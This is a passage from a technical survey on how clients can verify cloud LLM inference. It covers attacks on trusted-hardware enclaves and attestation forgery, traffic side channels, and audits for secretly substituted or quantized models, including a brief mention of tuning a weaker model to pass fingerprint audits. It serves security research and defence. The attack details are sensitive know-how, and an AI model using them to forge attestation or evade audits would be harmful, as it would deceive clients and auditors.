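Chip makers design enclaves to withstand hostile software, including the operator's own, but do not promise protection against someone who opens the running server and attaches a device to its circuits. A hospital that rents enclaves from a large cloud company may be able to accept this risk, since the company has little to gain from physically tampering with its own machines. A dishonest provider with servers in its own building has a motive to tamper and physical access to the machines, and the client cannot see what it does there.

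In their primer on AMD's design, Asad and colleagues explain that its protection against physical attacks depends on whether the machine is running. A technician who takes a memory module home should get only encrypted data, but probing a running server is outside AMD's threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to resist. They argue that recent physical attacks confirm this distinction. That is a fair defence of AMD's wording, but it doesn't help a client who suspects the party holding the server.

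### Why encrypted memory is still open to attack

Before the processor writes an enclave's data to memory, it encrypts each block:

$$c = E_k(a, m)$$

Here *m* is the data, *a* is its address in memory and *k* is the enclave's key. The encrypted block *c* does not depend on when the processor wrote it, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces identical blocks, and an observer can tell that a value has come back. If someone puts an old block back at its address, the processor decrypts it normally and carries on with out-of-date data, because the encryption lacks the protection cryptographers call freshness.

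SEV-SNP's ownership table blocks this when a hypervisor tries it through software, but not when someone tampers with the connection between the processor and the memory.

### Devices on the memory connection

The BadRAM attack, which researchers at KU Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham disclosed in December 2024, made a memory module report more memory than it had. The extra addresses led to cells that an enclave might already be using, so an attacker could reach the enclave's data through a second address that the ownership table did not protect. Help Net Security's *BadRAM* puts the cost of the equipment at around $10 and quotes the researchers as saying they completely compromised AMD's system.

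AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists third- and fourth-generation EPYC server processors as affected. It also shows that some attackers need no physical access, for instance those who control the machine's software when its memory module accepts changes to its reported size. AMD released firmware that checks for duplicate addresses at startup and records the result in the attestation report. According to the news site SecurityWeek, the researchers confirmed that the update works.

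Much the same team then got around that check with Battering RAM, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The board behaves normally during startup and only later makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell. KU Leuven says the board costs less than 50 euros and the attack leaves no trace. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, says the attack gave the researchers full access to memory protected by Intel's SGX, an older design that isolates single programs, and let them falsify attestation on SEV-SNP.

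WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, is a passive attack that records encrypted data without altering it. The same value always encrypts the same way at a given address, so the researchers recorded encrypted blocks for data with few possible values and built a dictionary to translate the blocks back. According to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*, the American and European teams worked independently and published within days of each other.

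In October 2025 the WireTap researchers extended their method to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* presents the result as an attack on enclaves that are supposed to stay secure even when an attacker fully controls the machine. AMD's latest processors can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but not from a device that reads the signals on the wires.

DDRop, a newer attack, blocks some writes to memory, so the processor reads an old value as if it were current. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that an attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to install a device. The researchers took full control of virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX and forged attestation. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD.

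| Attack | Equipment cost | Processors affected | What the attacker gains | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | About $10 | AMD EPYC, third and fourth generation | Access to enclave memory and false attestation | Firmware fix |
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Access to SGX memory and false attestation on AMD | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Intel Xeon, third generation | Secrets from SGX, including attestation keys | Out of scope |
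| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel Xeon, fourth and fifth generation, and Xeon 6; AMD EPYC with DDR5 | Attestation keys on Intel and private data on AMD | Out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
| DDRop | Under $200 | Intel TDX and SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | Full control and forged attestation on TDX, less on AMD | Out of scope |

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel says the new research does not change its position on physical attacks. AMD says it plans no mitigations, both in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to Battering RAM.

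The low prices cover only the parts, not the skill the attacks require, and all these results come from laboratories. A provider might also find it cheaper to cheat customers who never check attestation. Still, the researchers have published DDRop's design and code, so others could repeat the attack with less expertise than its inventors needed.

### A root secret extracted by software

Chip makers cannot dismiss every attack as physical. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) needed no physical access to extract the secret from which an AMD Milan processor derives its attestation keys. Milan is the third EPYC generation and the first with SEV-SNP.

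AMD had designed these keys so that a break-in on old firmware would not compromise newer firmware. The chip starts from a root secret stored in its fuses and hashes it repeatedly. Leaving out some layers of the real design, the calculation is:

$$s_{255} = s_{root}, \qquad s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

The chip's signing key for firmware version *v* comes from the value *s*ᵥ. An attacker who breaks into version 10 can calculate the values for versions 9 and below, but would have to reverse a hash to get the value for version 11. Anyone with the root secret can calculate every version's value.

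Shen and Qin used an old flaw to run their own program on AMD's security processor. They then found that the chip blocked attempts to read the root secret from the fuses but allowed writes to them, which was enough to recover the secret. An administrator can install the necessary old firmware through the server's remote management system, so the attack is within SEV-SNP's own threat model, which treats the host's software as hostile.

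AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) says that the old flaw cannot be exploited on firmware released since a 2021 fix. When Shen and Qin reported the fuse weakness, AMD replied that it saw no need for action because an attacker would have to exploit the old flaw first. This makes sense for a server whose owner keeps the firmware up to date and intruders out, but not when the owner is the attacker. The owner can reinstall the old firmware, extract the secret and compute the key for the newest version. A client that insists on recent firmware would then accept a report forged with that key.

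Shen and Qin tested one Milan model, the EPYC 7413, and published source code for the whole attack. The result may not apply to later generations, but these have had software flaws too. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, in which a malicious host leaves part of AMD's internal memory routing unlocked during startup, then reads confidential memory and forges reports. Shen and Qin list several more attacks, including EntrySign, which loads unauthorised microcode (the low-level instructions that control the processor). AMD has issued updates for these.

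### What one leaked key can sign

An attestation signature shows that whoever signed the report had the chip's key. If the key has left the chip, the report may not have come from an enclave.

Suppose a dishonest provider has a leaked key and receives the hospital's request from the earlier example. It writes a report in ordinary software, with the expected measurement copied from a public log, the latest firmware version and the debug flag off. It puts the hospital's nonce and its own server's public key in the report data, then signs the report with the leaked key. All six of the hospital's checks pass, and the hospital sends the patient's record to a machine with no enclave.

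The provider needs to extract a key from only one processor, which could be in an old server. A malicious router with such a key could also pose as an honest provider's enclave by presenting a forged report that contains the router's own encryption key. This would expose the honest provider's customers even though the provider's machines were secure. The client could prevent this by checking that the report came from one of the provider's chips, but the measurement alone does not identify the chip.

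Each Intel processor has a certification key, which Intel certifies. That key certifies a second key, which signs the quotes that clients check. According to Shen and Qin, TEE.fail extracted the complete certification key from a TDX machine. An attacker who has it can certify their own signing key and produce quotes whose certificates trace back to Intel.

The damage extends to GPUs, because the processor's report is what ties a GPU's report to the server. A provider that can forge the processor's report can attach a genuine report from a GPU anywhere. TEE.fail demonstrated this by running GPU work outside the enclave while passing NVIDIA's attestation checks, without breaking the GPU itself.

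Model developers are also at risk, because a key broker would release the decryption key for a closed model's weights to a forged enclave. The attacker could then copy the weights, and withdrawing access later would not undo the theft.

Forged receipts may cause trouble for longer than stolen prompts. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) use a language model in an enclave to issue credentials based on private data, such as a person's purchase history. They limit how long the data stays in the enclave, but point out that a credential from a compromised enclave remains valid even if the compromise was brief. The same applies to a signed receipt for a model's answer.

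### What leaks when nothing breaks

Even an enclave that works perfectly sends its answers over a network, where an observer can see the length and timing of each streamed piece despite TLS encryption. Together these form a pattern that partly depends on what the model wrote.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or, two researchers at Microsoft, trained classifiers to recognise conversations about a chosen topic, such as money laundering, from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. Across 28 models, the classifiers often scored above 98% on a measure that combines the share of target conversations they found with the share of their alarms that were correct. In a harder case the researchers considered, with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, the classifier could still find 5% to 20% of the target conversations without a false alarm for many models. An internet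 company or a government could collect these patterns without the provider's help.

The attack identifies topics the observer has prepared for but does not recover the text. It works better when the observer's training examples resemble real conversations, so an observer looking for an unusual subject would probably do worse.

Padding is the obvious answer. If the provider adds filler until each piece has a length that is a multiple of *B* bytes, a piece of *n* bytes appears to have this length:

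$$n' = B\left\lceil \frac{n}{B} \right\rceil$$

Padding pieces to a multiple of 64 bytes, for example, makes pieces of 3 and 40 bytes look the same size. A larger block hides more but uses more bandwidth. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending several tokens together, and inserting dummy packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random text of varying length to their streamed responses. Padding doesn't hide the pauses between pieces, and a provider can hide those only by delaying some pieces or sending dummy traffic.

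Enclave designers often accept this kind of leak. Breckenridge and colleagues use a formal definition of privacy that allows an observer to learn the length of each request and of the resulting credential, so their security proof would hold for a system that never pads its messages.

The machine's operator can see more than an outsider on the network because it controls when the virtual machine runs and can observe when it pauses and how long its operations take. SNPeek, a toolkit for measuring these leaks on AMD processors, records such signals and uses statistics and machine learning to estimate what they reveal. AMD's *SNPeek* describes the techniques as already known and outside its threat model, but says that newer Zen 5 processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor and another that deals with the processor's performance counters. The timing of the virtual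 machine's pauses remains visible.

### What updates and revocation restore

A firmware update can repair a flaw in the software that runs the enclave, but it restores the client's protection only if the client can tell that the machine has installed it. The fix for BadRAM is a good example because it adds a field to the attestation report, and the client can refuse any machine where that field is not set.

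Checking for a minimum firmware version is sometimes not enough to tell whether a machine is patched. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD patched the third to fifth EPYC generations against it, although it considers the attack out of scope. The update for Milan, the third generation, did not change the bootloader's version number, so a client that checks only this number presumably can't distinguish a patched machine from an unpatched one. AMD tells clients to check a status field in the attestation report instead. According to Asad and colleagues, the newest version of the report also lists which fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now.

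Clients are sometimes better off refusing a feature than relying on a patch for it. Live migration, for example, moves a running virtual machine to another server. Breckenridge and colleagues require clients to reject machines that have it enabled, because of an attack that gave a malicious hypervisor access to memory protected by TDX.

All of these checks rely on the report, so they are useless if the provider has the signing key and can forge a report that passes them. The client then needs the chip maker to revoke the key's certificate. Revocation restores trust in the remaining chips, but it can't retrieve data the client has already sent.

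It also requires someone to notice the theft, and a provider that extracts a key from its own server will not report it. An investigator might see the same chip identifier appear in two distant places, but some cloud companies use an alternative AMD key whose certificates omit the identifier to protect privacy.

The Milan attack calls for a broader response, since any owner of an affected chip could repeat it. AMD signs the certificates for each processor family with a separate intermediate key, so a client should be able to refuse the whole Milan generation without waiting for AMD to revoke individual certificates. This would also cut off honest providers that still use those servers. Replacing leaked keys does little against a provider that still has a device on the memory connection, because it can extract the new keys in the same way.

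### Proving where the machine is

If the hardware is safe only in a building where nobody tampers with it, the client could ask for evidence of which building it is in. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose a way to provide that evidence for enclaves that run on a known cloud company's machines.

Ordinary attestation does not include the machine's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) links the relay attacks that Sardar and colleagues found to this omission.

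Proof of Cloud adds a second signature from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records hashes of a machine's software as it starts and signs them. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and Intel certifies the processor. The client checks both signatures and compares the startup hashes in the two reports. A provider that ran the enclave on a server at home could get Intel's signature but would have no report from a TPM certified by the cloud company.

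A cleverer provider might rent one cloud machine for its TPM report and combine that report with an Intel report from the server at home. To prevent this, the design links the two reports to the same physical machine. When the customer rents a whole server, Intel's hardware also measures the hypervisor as it starts, and the TPM's signing key is available only if those measurements match. Rezabek and colleagues proved in a formal model that the protocol stops this attack, and built a version on Intel servers at Google Cloud. The protocol does not yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks TDX's registers for measuring software after startup.

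This restores the assumption that nobody is physically attacking the machine, if the client trusts the cloud company. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a company like Google would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by tampering with a customer's server. That seems reasonable when a provider is cheating on model quality, because the cloud company has nothing to gain. The argument is weaker if a government orders the cloud company to cooperate, and researchers at KU Leuven list large-scale government surveillance as one way an attacker might get access to a server.

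The method gives less assurance when the provider runs its own data centres. The provider could certify its own TPMs, but the client would have to trust what the provider says about its own buildings. For the evidence to be useful, an outside party would have to certify the machines and control access to them.

### Requiring more than one vendor's signature

Another response is to require signatures from several companies, as Apple does on Google's servers. Proof of Cloud similarly combines Intel's signature with the cloud company's.

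Requiring signatures from two vendors protects best against a failure confined to one company, such as the Milan flaw. Someone who stole that chip's root secret could forge AMD's evidence but would still lack the other vendor's key. The protection is weaker if both signatures depend on the same vulnerable part. Evidence from an Intel processor and an AMD processor would give less protection against DDRop than two vendors would suggest, because neither design guarantees that memory reads return the latest data. Signatures from a processor and a separate security chip work better, though the client should also check that the second chip's evidence covers the software handling its data. If that evidence covers only the server's startup firmware, a provider could leave the firmware unchanged and still read prompts from memory.

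## Checking a provider by testing its outputs or repeating its work

A client can check a provider's work without relying on trusted hardware at the provider's site, either by comparing the provider's answers with answers known to come from the genuine model or by running the model again. The loosest checks need only a batch of genuine answers. Stricter checks need the model's weights, and the strictest also need the full prompt and the random numbers the provider used to choose each token.

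### Comparing batches of answers

The method in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) is a standard statistical test of whether two samples come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a source it trusts, such as its own copy of the model, and measures how alike the answers are. One simple measure, *k*, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the two batches is then:

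$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here *x* and *x′* are trusted answers, and *y* and *y′* are the provider's. If both batches come from the same model, answers agree across the batches about as often as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To find out how large a distance can arise by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles answers between the two batches and recalculates the distance. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same test to the tools a model chooses instead of the words it writes.

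Cai and colleagues tried this test and several simpler ones against providers that cheat in subtle ways. They first trained classifiers to tell a model's full-precision outputs from its quantized ones, using 10,000 outputs from each version. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers had reached about 98% accuracy when comparing entirely different models.

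Asking the model what it is also failed as a check. Across 500 identity questions per model, the answers named the family and developer but rarely gave the correct size or precision. A system prompt telling the model it was Meta's LLaMA usually changed even the family name it gave.

Benchmarks were no better at revealing quantization. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on a broad knowledge test at full precision and 77.84% at 8 bits. On a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher.

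The batch comparison did best, but only when the provider cheated on every answer. For the smaller models, it detected a switch to 8 bits less than 20% of the time. It worked better on a larger model, but when Cai and colleagues quantized only 20% of the answers, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false alarm rate the test allowed.

### Why honest answers differ

An auditor may not be able to replace statistical tests with an exact comparison of answers, even after telling the provider to always pick the most likely token, which should make answers repeatable. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts with this setting to several services and to their own copies of two models, and the services' answers never exactly matched the local ones.

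Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. The order a GPU uses depends on its design, its software and how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the answer then differs too. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, mention an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software, always picking the most likely token, and got 80 different answers.

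Honest providers also choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. An auditor who compares a provider with one reference setup may mistake these choices for cheating.

### Audits of resold models

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined shadow APIs, services that resell access to closed models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they compared three of the most popular with the official APIs on eight models.

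The study used LLMmap, a tool that sends chosen questions to a model and matches the answers to a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. The study also ran the batch comparison, and checked both methods on six of its own endpoints, where the model was known. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. The batch comparison wrongly flagged 4.7% and missed 18.7%.

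Not all 11 mismatches look like cheating for profit. One service's GPT-4o-mini matched the more expensive GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini matched the more expensive GPT-5. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small probably could not come that close, so the match may be wrong, or the services may have sent it only some of the requests.

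The clearest sign of a problem was Gemini-2.5-flash's accuracy on medical exam questions, which was about 37% through the three services, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. The identity test had suggested that all three were running this model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. An identity test would miss this, so they recommend testing performance as well.

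*KBF* (2026) reports better results with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions it was tested on and flagged none of the 16 honest controls. With so few controls, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 17%.

A determined provider can prepare for tests like these. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) mentions GhostPrint, a study that fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprinting audits.

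For a closed model, the genuine answers used for comparison have to come from the developer's own API, so an auditor can test a reseller this way but not the developer.

### Scoring answers with the model's weights

An auditor with a copy of the weights can calculate how likely the promised model was to write each token of an answer. Some APIs also return the probabilities that the provider's model gave its tokens, and the auditor can compare the two. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software check, but they illustrate it with example runs and do not give a detection rate. In their tests, the probabilities also varied between GPUs and software versions. The check works only if the provider returns probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic returned none. A dishonest provider could also return genuine probabilities only when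 it recognised a test.

*API-TAIL* needs only the text of the answers and the weights, and it allows for differences between honest providers. For each token, it calculates the surprisal *s*, which is high when the model considered the token unlikely. It then compares the total for the answer with what the model would produce on average:

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

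Here *T* is the temperature, and *H* and *σ²* are the average and variance of the surprisal the model expects at each token. An answer the promised model wrote at temperature *T* should usually score near zero.

The auditor doesn't know the provider's settings, so the test picks the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch add up to roughly zero. This corrects for settings that shift every answer's score in the same direction. An answer from a different model still scores high, because it contains tokens that are unlikely under the promised model at any temperature. The test flags the provider if too many answers score above 3. The limit was between 5 and 8 out of 200 answers, based on 16 to 19 honest setups that the researchers ran themselves.

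The test flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. If it had not allowed for unusual settings that penalise repeated words, it would have flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits.

The next table shows how often the test detected a provider that claimed to serve Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10% of 200 requests with another model. Short answers had up to 30 tokens and long answers up to 400.

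| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a sibling of a different design | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from a third party | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |

An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. When the batch comparison had to allow for the same range of honest settings, it detected none of the 10% substitutions it was tested on.

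The zero in the last row shows that the result depends on both which model the provider substitutes and how the provider runs it. The test also almost never flagged three services that openly run Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, so a provider could probably quantize this model secretly without failing the audit.

### Fingerprints from inside the model

A provider can make checking easier by sending some of the model's internal values with each answer. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Sending all of them would take far too much space, so *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compresses them into a fingerprint.

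1. Every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and notes their positions. Rounding errors mostly affect small values, so the largest ones stay nearly the same on different machines.
2. It finds a polynomial that gives the right activation at each position. The polynomial's 128 coefficients take up 256 bytes, and the whole fingerprint takes 258.
3. The checker runs the prompt and the finished answer through its own copy of the model and finds the 128 largest activations.
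4. It compares the two sets and rejects the answer if more than 38 values differ in their exponent, the part of a number that gives its rough size, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

The checker can process the whole answer at once, while the provider had to generate it one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues say processing text this way is often three to five times as fast as generating it.

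Ong and colleagues found that honest runs across different GPUs and software differed in at most 28 exponents. Their smallest change to the prompt, a short hidden instruction to praise tacos, caused at least 67 mismatches. The test made no errors in their experiments, but 8-bit and 16-bit runs were hard to tell apart unless the provider and the checker used the same setup.

With SVIP, an earlier method, the checker doesn't need to run the large model. A trusted party trains a small model to turn the large model's last-layer activations into a label that depends on the input, and the checker compares that label with the one it expects. The comparison below, from Ong and colleagues, uses Llama-2-13B.

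| | TOPLOC | SVIP |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent per token | 8 bytes | 20 KB |
| Provider's extra time per token | 0.26 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Checking time | 81 ms | 5.6 ms |
| Honest runs rejected | 0% | 3% |
| Cheating runs accepted | 0% | 4.41% |

SVIP protects its small model with a secret that changes regularly. Ong and colleagues warn that a provider could obtain the secret by signing up as a client.

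*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) identifies another weakness in SVIP. The checker requests the fingerprint after the provider has answered, so the provider can answer with a cheap model and run the real one only when a checker asks. Liu's remedy is to make the provider commit to a record of the model's activations along with the answer, before it knows which parts the checker will ask to see. This caught all 17 simulated cheats, all of which passed an SVIP-style check. The commitment added at most 2.1% to the running time, but the tests covered only models with up to 9 billion weights.

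Fingerprints have a more basic limit, because they show only that the promised model has read the answer. A provider could write an answer with a cheaper model, run the text through the promised one, and send a valid fingerprint. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this. In Liu's test system, this trick saved a cheating provider only about 3% of the time that honest service takes. However, if reading is several times as fast as writing, the saving on long answers could be much larger.

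### Running the model again with the same random numbers

DiFR avoids this problem by checking how the provider chose each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds some randomness before choosing. Many systems do this with the Gumbel-max method, which adds a random number to each score and picks the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *gᵢ* is the random number. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same seed can generate them again.

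Suppose the promised model scores one token 2.0 and another 1.5, the seed gives them random numbers of 0.1 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. Adding the random numbers to the scores gives 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest provider picks the second token. A cheaper model might score the tokens 2.5 and 1.4, for totals of 2.6 and 2.3, and pick the first. The checker runs the promised model with the same seed and finds that the first token is 0.3 short of the winner. Karvonen and colleagues average these shortfalls over many tokens, capping very large ones, and flag the provider if the average is higher than honest machines produce.

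The provider's tokens matched the checker's more than 98% of the time in honest runs, which leaves little room to cheat. With 300 tokens, the method scored above 0.999 out of 1 at separating 4-bit models from honest ones. With a few thousand tokens, it also detected a wrong seed, compressed working memory, and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B. The temperature change was harder to detect on a larger model when the provider and the checker used different GPUs.

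The only extra information the provider needs to send is the seed, if the checker doesn't already have it. The seed should come at least partly from the client, because otherwise a dishonest provider could try many seeds and use whichever one made an answer from a cheaper model look genuine. If a provider doesn't support shared seeds, the client can already test open models by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness.

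Karvonen and colleagues also describe a fingerprint of the activations that detects 4-bit models from two tokens. Like TOPLOC, this method doesn't check how the provider chose the tokens.

These methods also help honest providers. Anthropic disclosed a bug in its software that prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens, which made some English conversations switch into Thai or Chinese. The bug went undetected for weeks. Regular comparison with a trusted copy should detect such a bug sooner.

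Customers of closed models can't use any of these methods because, as Song points out, they don't have the weights, the seed or the full text the model read, including hidden prompts and reasoning. A provider of an open model can also block these checks by adding a secret system prompt. The methods could still help the developer of a closed model check a cloud company that runs it, or help an auditor given access by the developer.

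### Sharing the checking among several parties

A client that can't run the model could pay two providers to answer the same request and investigate only if they disagree. Verde, a system from 2025, uses a version of this idea called refereed delegation. The two providers commit to all their intermediate results, and a referee looks for the first one that differs. It starts by comparing the results at the halfway point. If they match, the first difference comes later, and if not, it comes at or before that point. Each comparison halves the steps left to search, so a computation of a million steps takes about 20 comparisons. The referee then repeats only the step where the providers first disagreed to find out which was wrong.

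Running the same query with two or more providers and comparing the results costs at least twice as much as getting a single answer. The results must also match exactly, because otherwise ordinary rounding differences would look like cheating. Karvonen and colleagues note that special software can make results match exactly on identical hardware.

In principle, the method always catches a cheating provider if the other provider is honest. Song points out that a closed model usually has only one provider, so there may be no honest second provider. Even if two cloud companies offer the same closed model, the developer may have given both the same substitute model.

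Proof of sampling repeats only some of the work. Each provider puts down a deposit, and the system randomly draws a small share of answers for other participants to run again. If an answer turns out to be wrong, its provider loses the deposit. Suppose cheating on one answer saves the provider *c*, the system checks each answer with probability *p*, and the deposit is *S*. Cheating doesn't pay if:

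$$pS > c$$

If cheating saves one cent per answer and the system checks 1% of answers, forfeiting any deposit above $1 when caught makes cheating unprofitable on average. A provider could still give a few wrong answers undetected, but its chance of giving 300 undetected is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

This assumes the checkers do their job. A checker can also save money by approving answers without running the model, so checkers have to put down deposits too, and the system has to test them, for example by including answers it knows are wrong. Checking adds little cost because it covers so few answers. But the checkers need a copy of the model, which rules out closed models, and they have to read the user's prompt, so the method is unsuitable for private data.

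### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

All these methods require someone to repeat at least part of the computation. Most of the work in running a language model is multiplying large matrices, and in 1977 Rusins Freivalds described a way to check the result of such a multiplication that is much faster than repeating it.

Suppose a provider claims that *C* is the product of *A* and *B*. The checker picks a random vector *r* and calculates *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*. If *C* is correct, the two results must be equal. Take these matrices:

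$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

The provider returns a matrix *C* with 51 in place of 50. If the checker picks *r* = (1,1), then *Br* = (11,15) and *A*(*Br*) = (41,93), but *Cr* = (41,94). The results differ, so the checker rejects the product. If it picks *r* = (1,0), then *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* are both (19,43), and the checker misses the error because this vector ignores the second column, where the error is.

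To find how often an error can get through, let *D* = *C* − *AB*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one entry that isn't zero, say in row *i* and column *j*. The check misses the error only if *Dr* is zero, which requires this for row *i*:

$$D_{ij}\,r_j = -\sum_{k\neq j} D_{ik}\,r_k$$

Suppose the checker has already picked every number in *r* except *r*ⱼ. The right-hand side is then fixed, so at most one value of *r*ⱼ makes the equation true. If the checker picks each number at random from *m* possible values, the chance of picking that one is at most 1/*m*. After *t* independent checks, the chance of missing the error every time is:

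$$\Pr[\text{miss}] \le m^{-t}$$

When the numbers can only be 0 or 1, one check misses an error at most half the time, and 20 checks all miss it less than one time in a million.

Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns in the usual way takes about 69 billion multiplications. One check takes about 50 million, roughly 1,400 times fewer. The provider must not know the vector *r* before it returns the product *C*, or it can choose an error that the check won't detect.

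### A small enclave that checks a GPU

Slalom, which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh introduced in 2018, used this check to combine a slow enclave with a fast, untrusted GPU. The enclave sent the matrix multiplications to the GPU, checked each result with a secret vector before using it, and did the small steps between multiplications itself. Because the model's weights don't change between requests, the enclave could multiply them by its vector once in advance, which reduced the computation needed for later checks. The check needs exact arithmetic, so Slalom converted the weights and inputs to whole numbers.

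Slalom could also hide the inputs from the GPU. The enclave added random numbers *u* to an input *x* and sent the GPU only the sum. The GPU computed *W*(*x* + *u*), and the enclave subtracted *Wu* to get *Wx*.

This division of work is much less efficient for language models. In a step called attention, the model calculates how much each token should depend on every earlier one. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens, each of the many parallel parts of each layer produces a table of 36 million entries. If the enclave does the steps between multiplications, these tables have to move back and forth between the enclave and the GPU, and the GPU spends much of its time waiting.

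*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes VeriAttn, which runs the whole attention step on the GPU. The enclave has to check two kinds of calculation.

The first is matrix multiplication with ordinary rounded numbers, for which an exact test would reject honest results. The enclave therefore uses random numbers from a normal distribution and accepts any difference smaller than a tolerance *ε*. If the largest row of errors in the GPU's result has length *σ*, the chance that a wrong result gets through is at most:

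$$2\Phi(\varepsilon/\sigma) - 1$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *σ* is ten times the tolerance, one check misses the error at most 8% of the time, and three checks all miss it about once in 2,000 times. Errors smaller than the tolerance usually pass the check, so the method works only if they are too small to matter.

The second calculation turns each attention score *s* into eˢ. Recalculating millions of exponentials would be slow, but multiplying them adds up the scores. The enclave picks secret whole numbers *a* and checks, within a tolerance, that the GPU's results *y* satisfy this equation for each row of the table:

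$$\log \prod_i y_i^{a_i} = \sum_i a_i s_i$$

For scores of 1 and 2 and secret numbers of 3 and 1, the product is e³ × e², or e⁵. Its logarithm is 5, which matches the sum of the scores multiplied by their secret numbers, 1 × 3 + 2 × 1. The enclave needs only one logarithm per row instead of one exponential per entry.

Chen and colleagues tested VeriAttn on an Intel server with four models of up to 14 billion weights. With prompts of 6,000 tokens, it produced the first token 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as a system that divided the work as Slalom does, and 3.1 to 5.2 times as fast as running everything in the enclave. Checking the calculations was 11 to 20 times as fast as repeating them. The researchers did not compare VeriAttn's speed with that of an unprotected GPU, which would presumably be faster.

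The enclave caught all the errors in 4,000 trials and rejected none of the 4,000 honest results, but the errors were random changes of at least 1% to some of the GPU's results. A dishonest provider would instead look for shortcuts whose errors stay within the tolerance, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

VeriAttn works with any GPU, so a provider doesn't need NVIDIA's confidential-computing GPUs. It also works for closed models, since the enclave holds the weights and checks the work for the client. The client needs attestation to know that the enclave is running the checks with the right weights. Unlike Slalom, VeriAttn doesn't hide anything from the GPU, so the provider can read the prompt and the answer.

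The checks also depend on the enclave keeping its random vectors secret. A provider could learn the vectors by reading the enclave's memory, for instance with a device on the memory connection. It could then return wrong results that pass the checks, as the 51 did when the vector was (1,0).

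## Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

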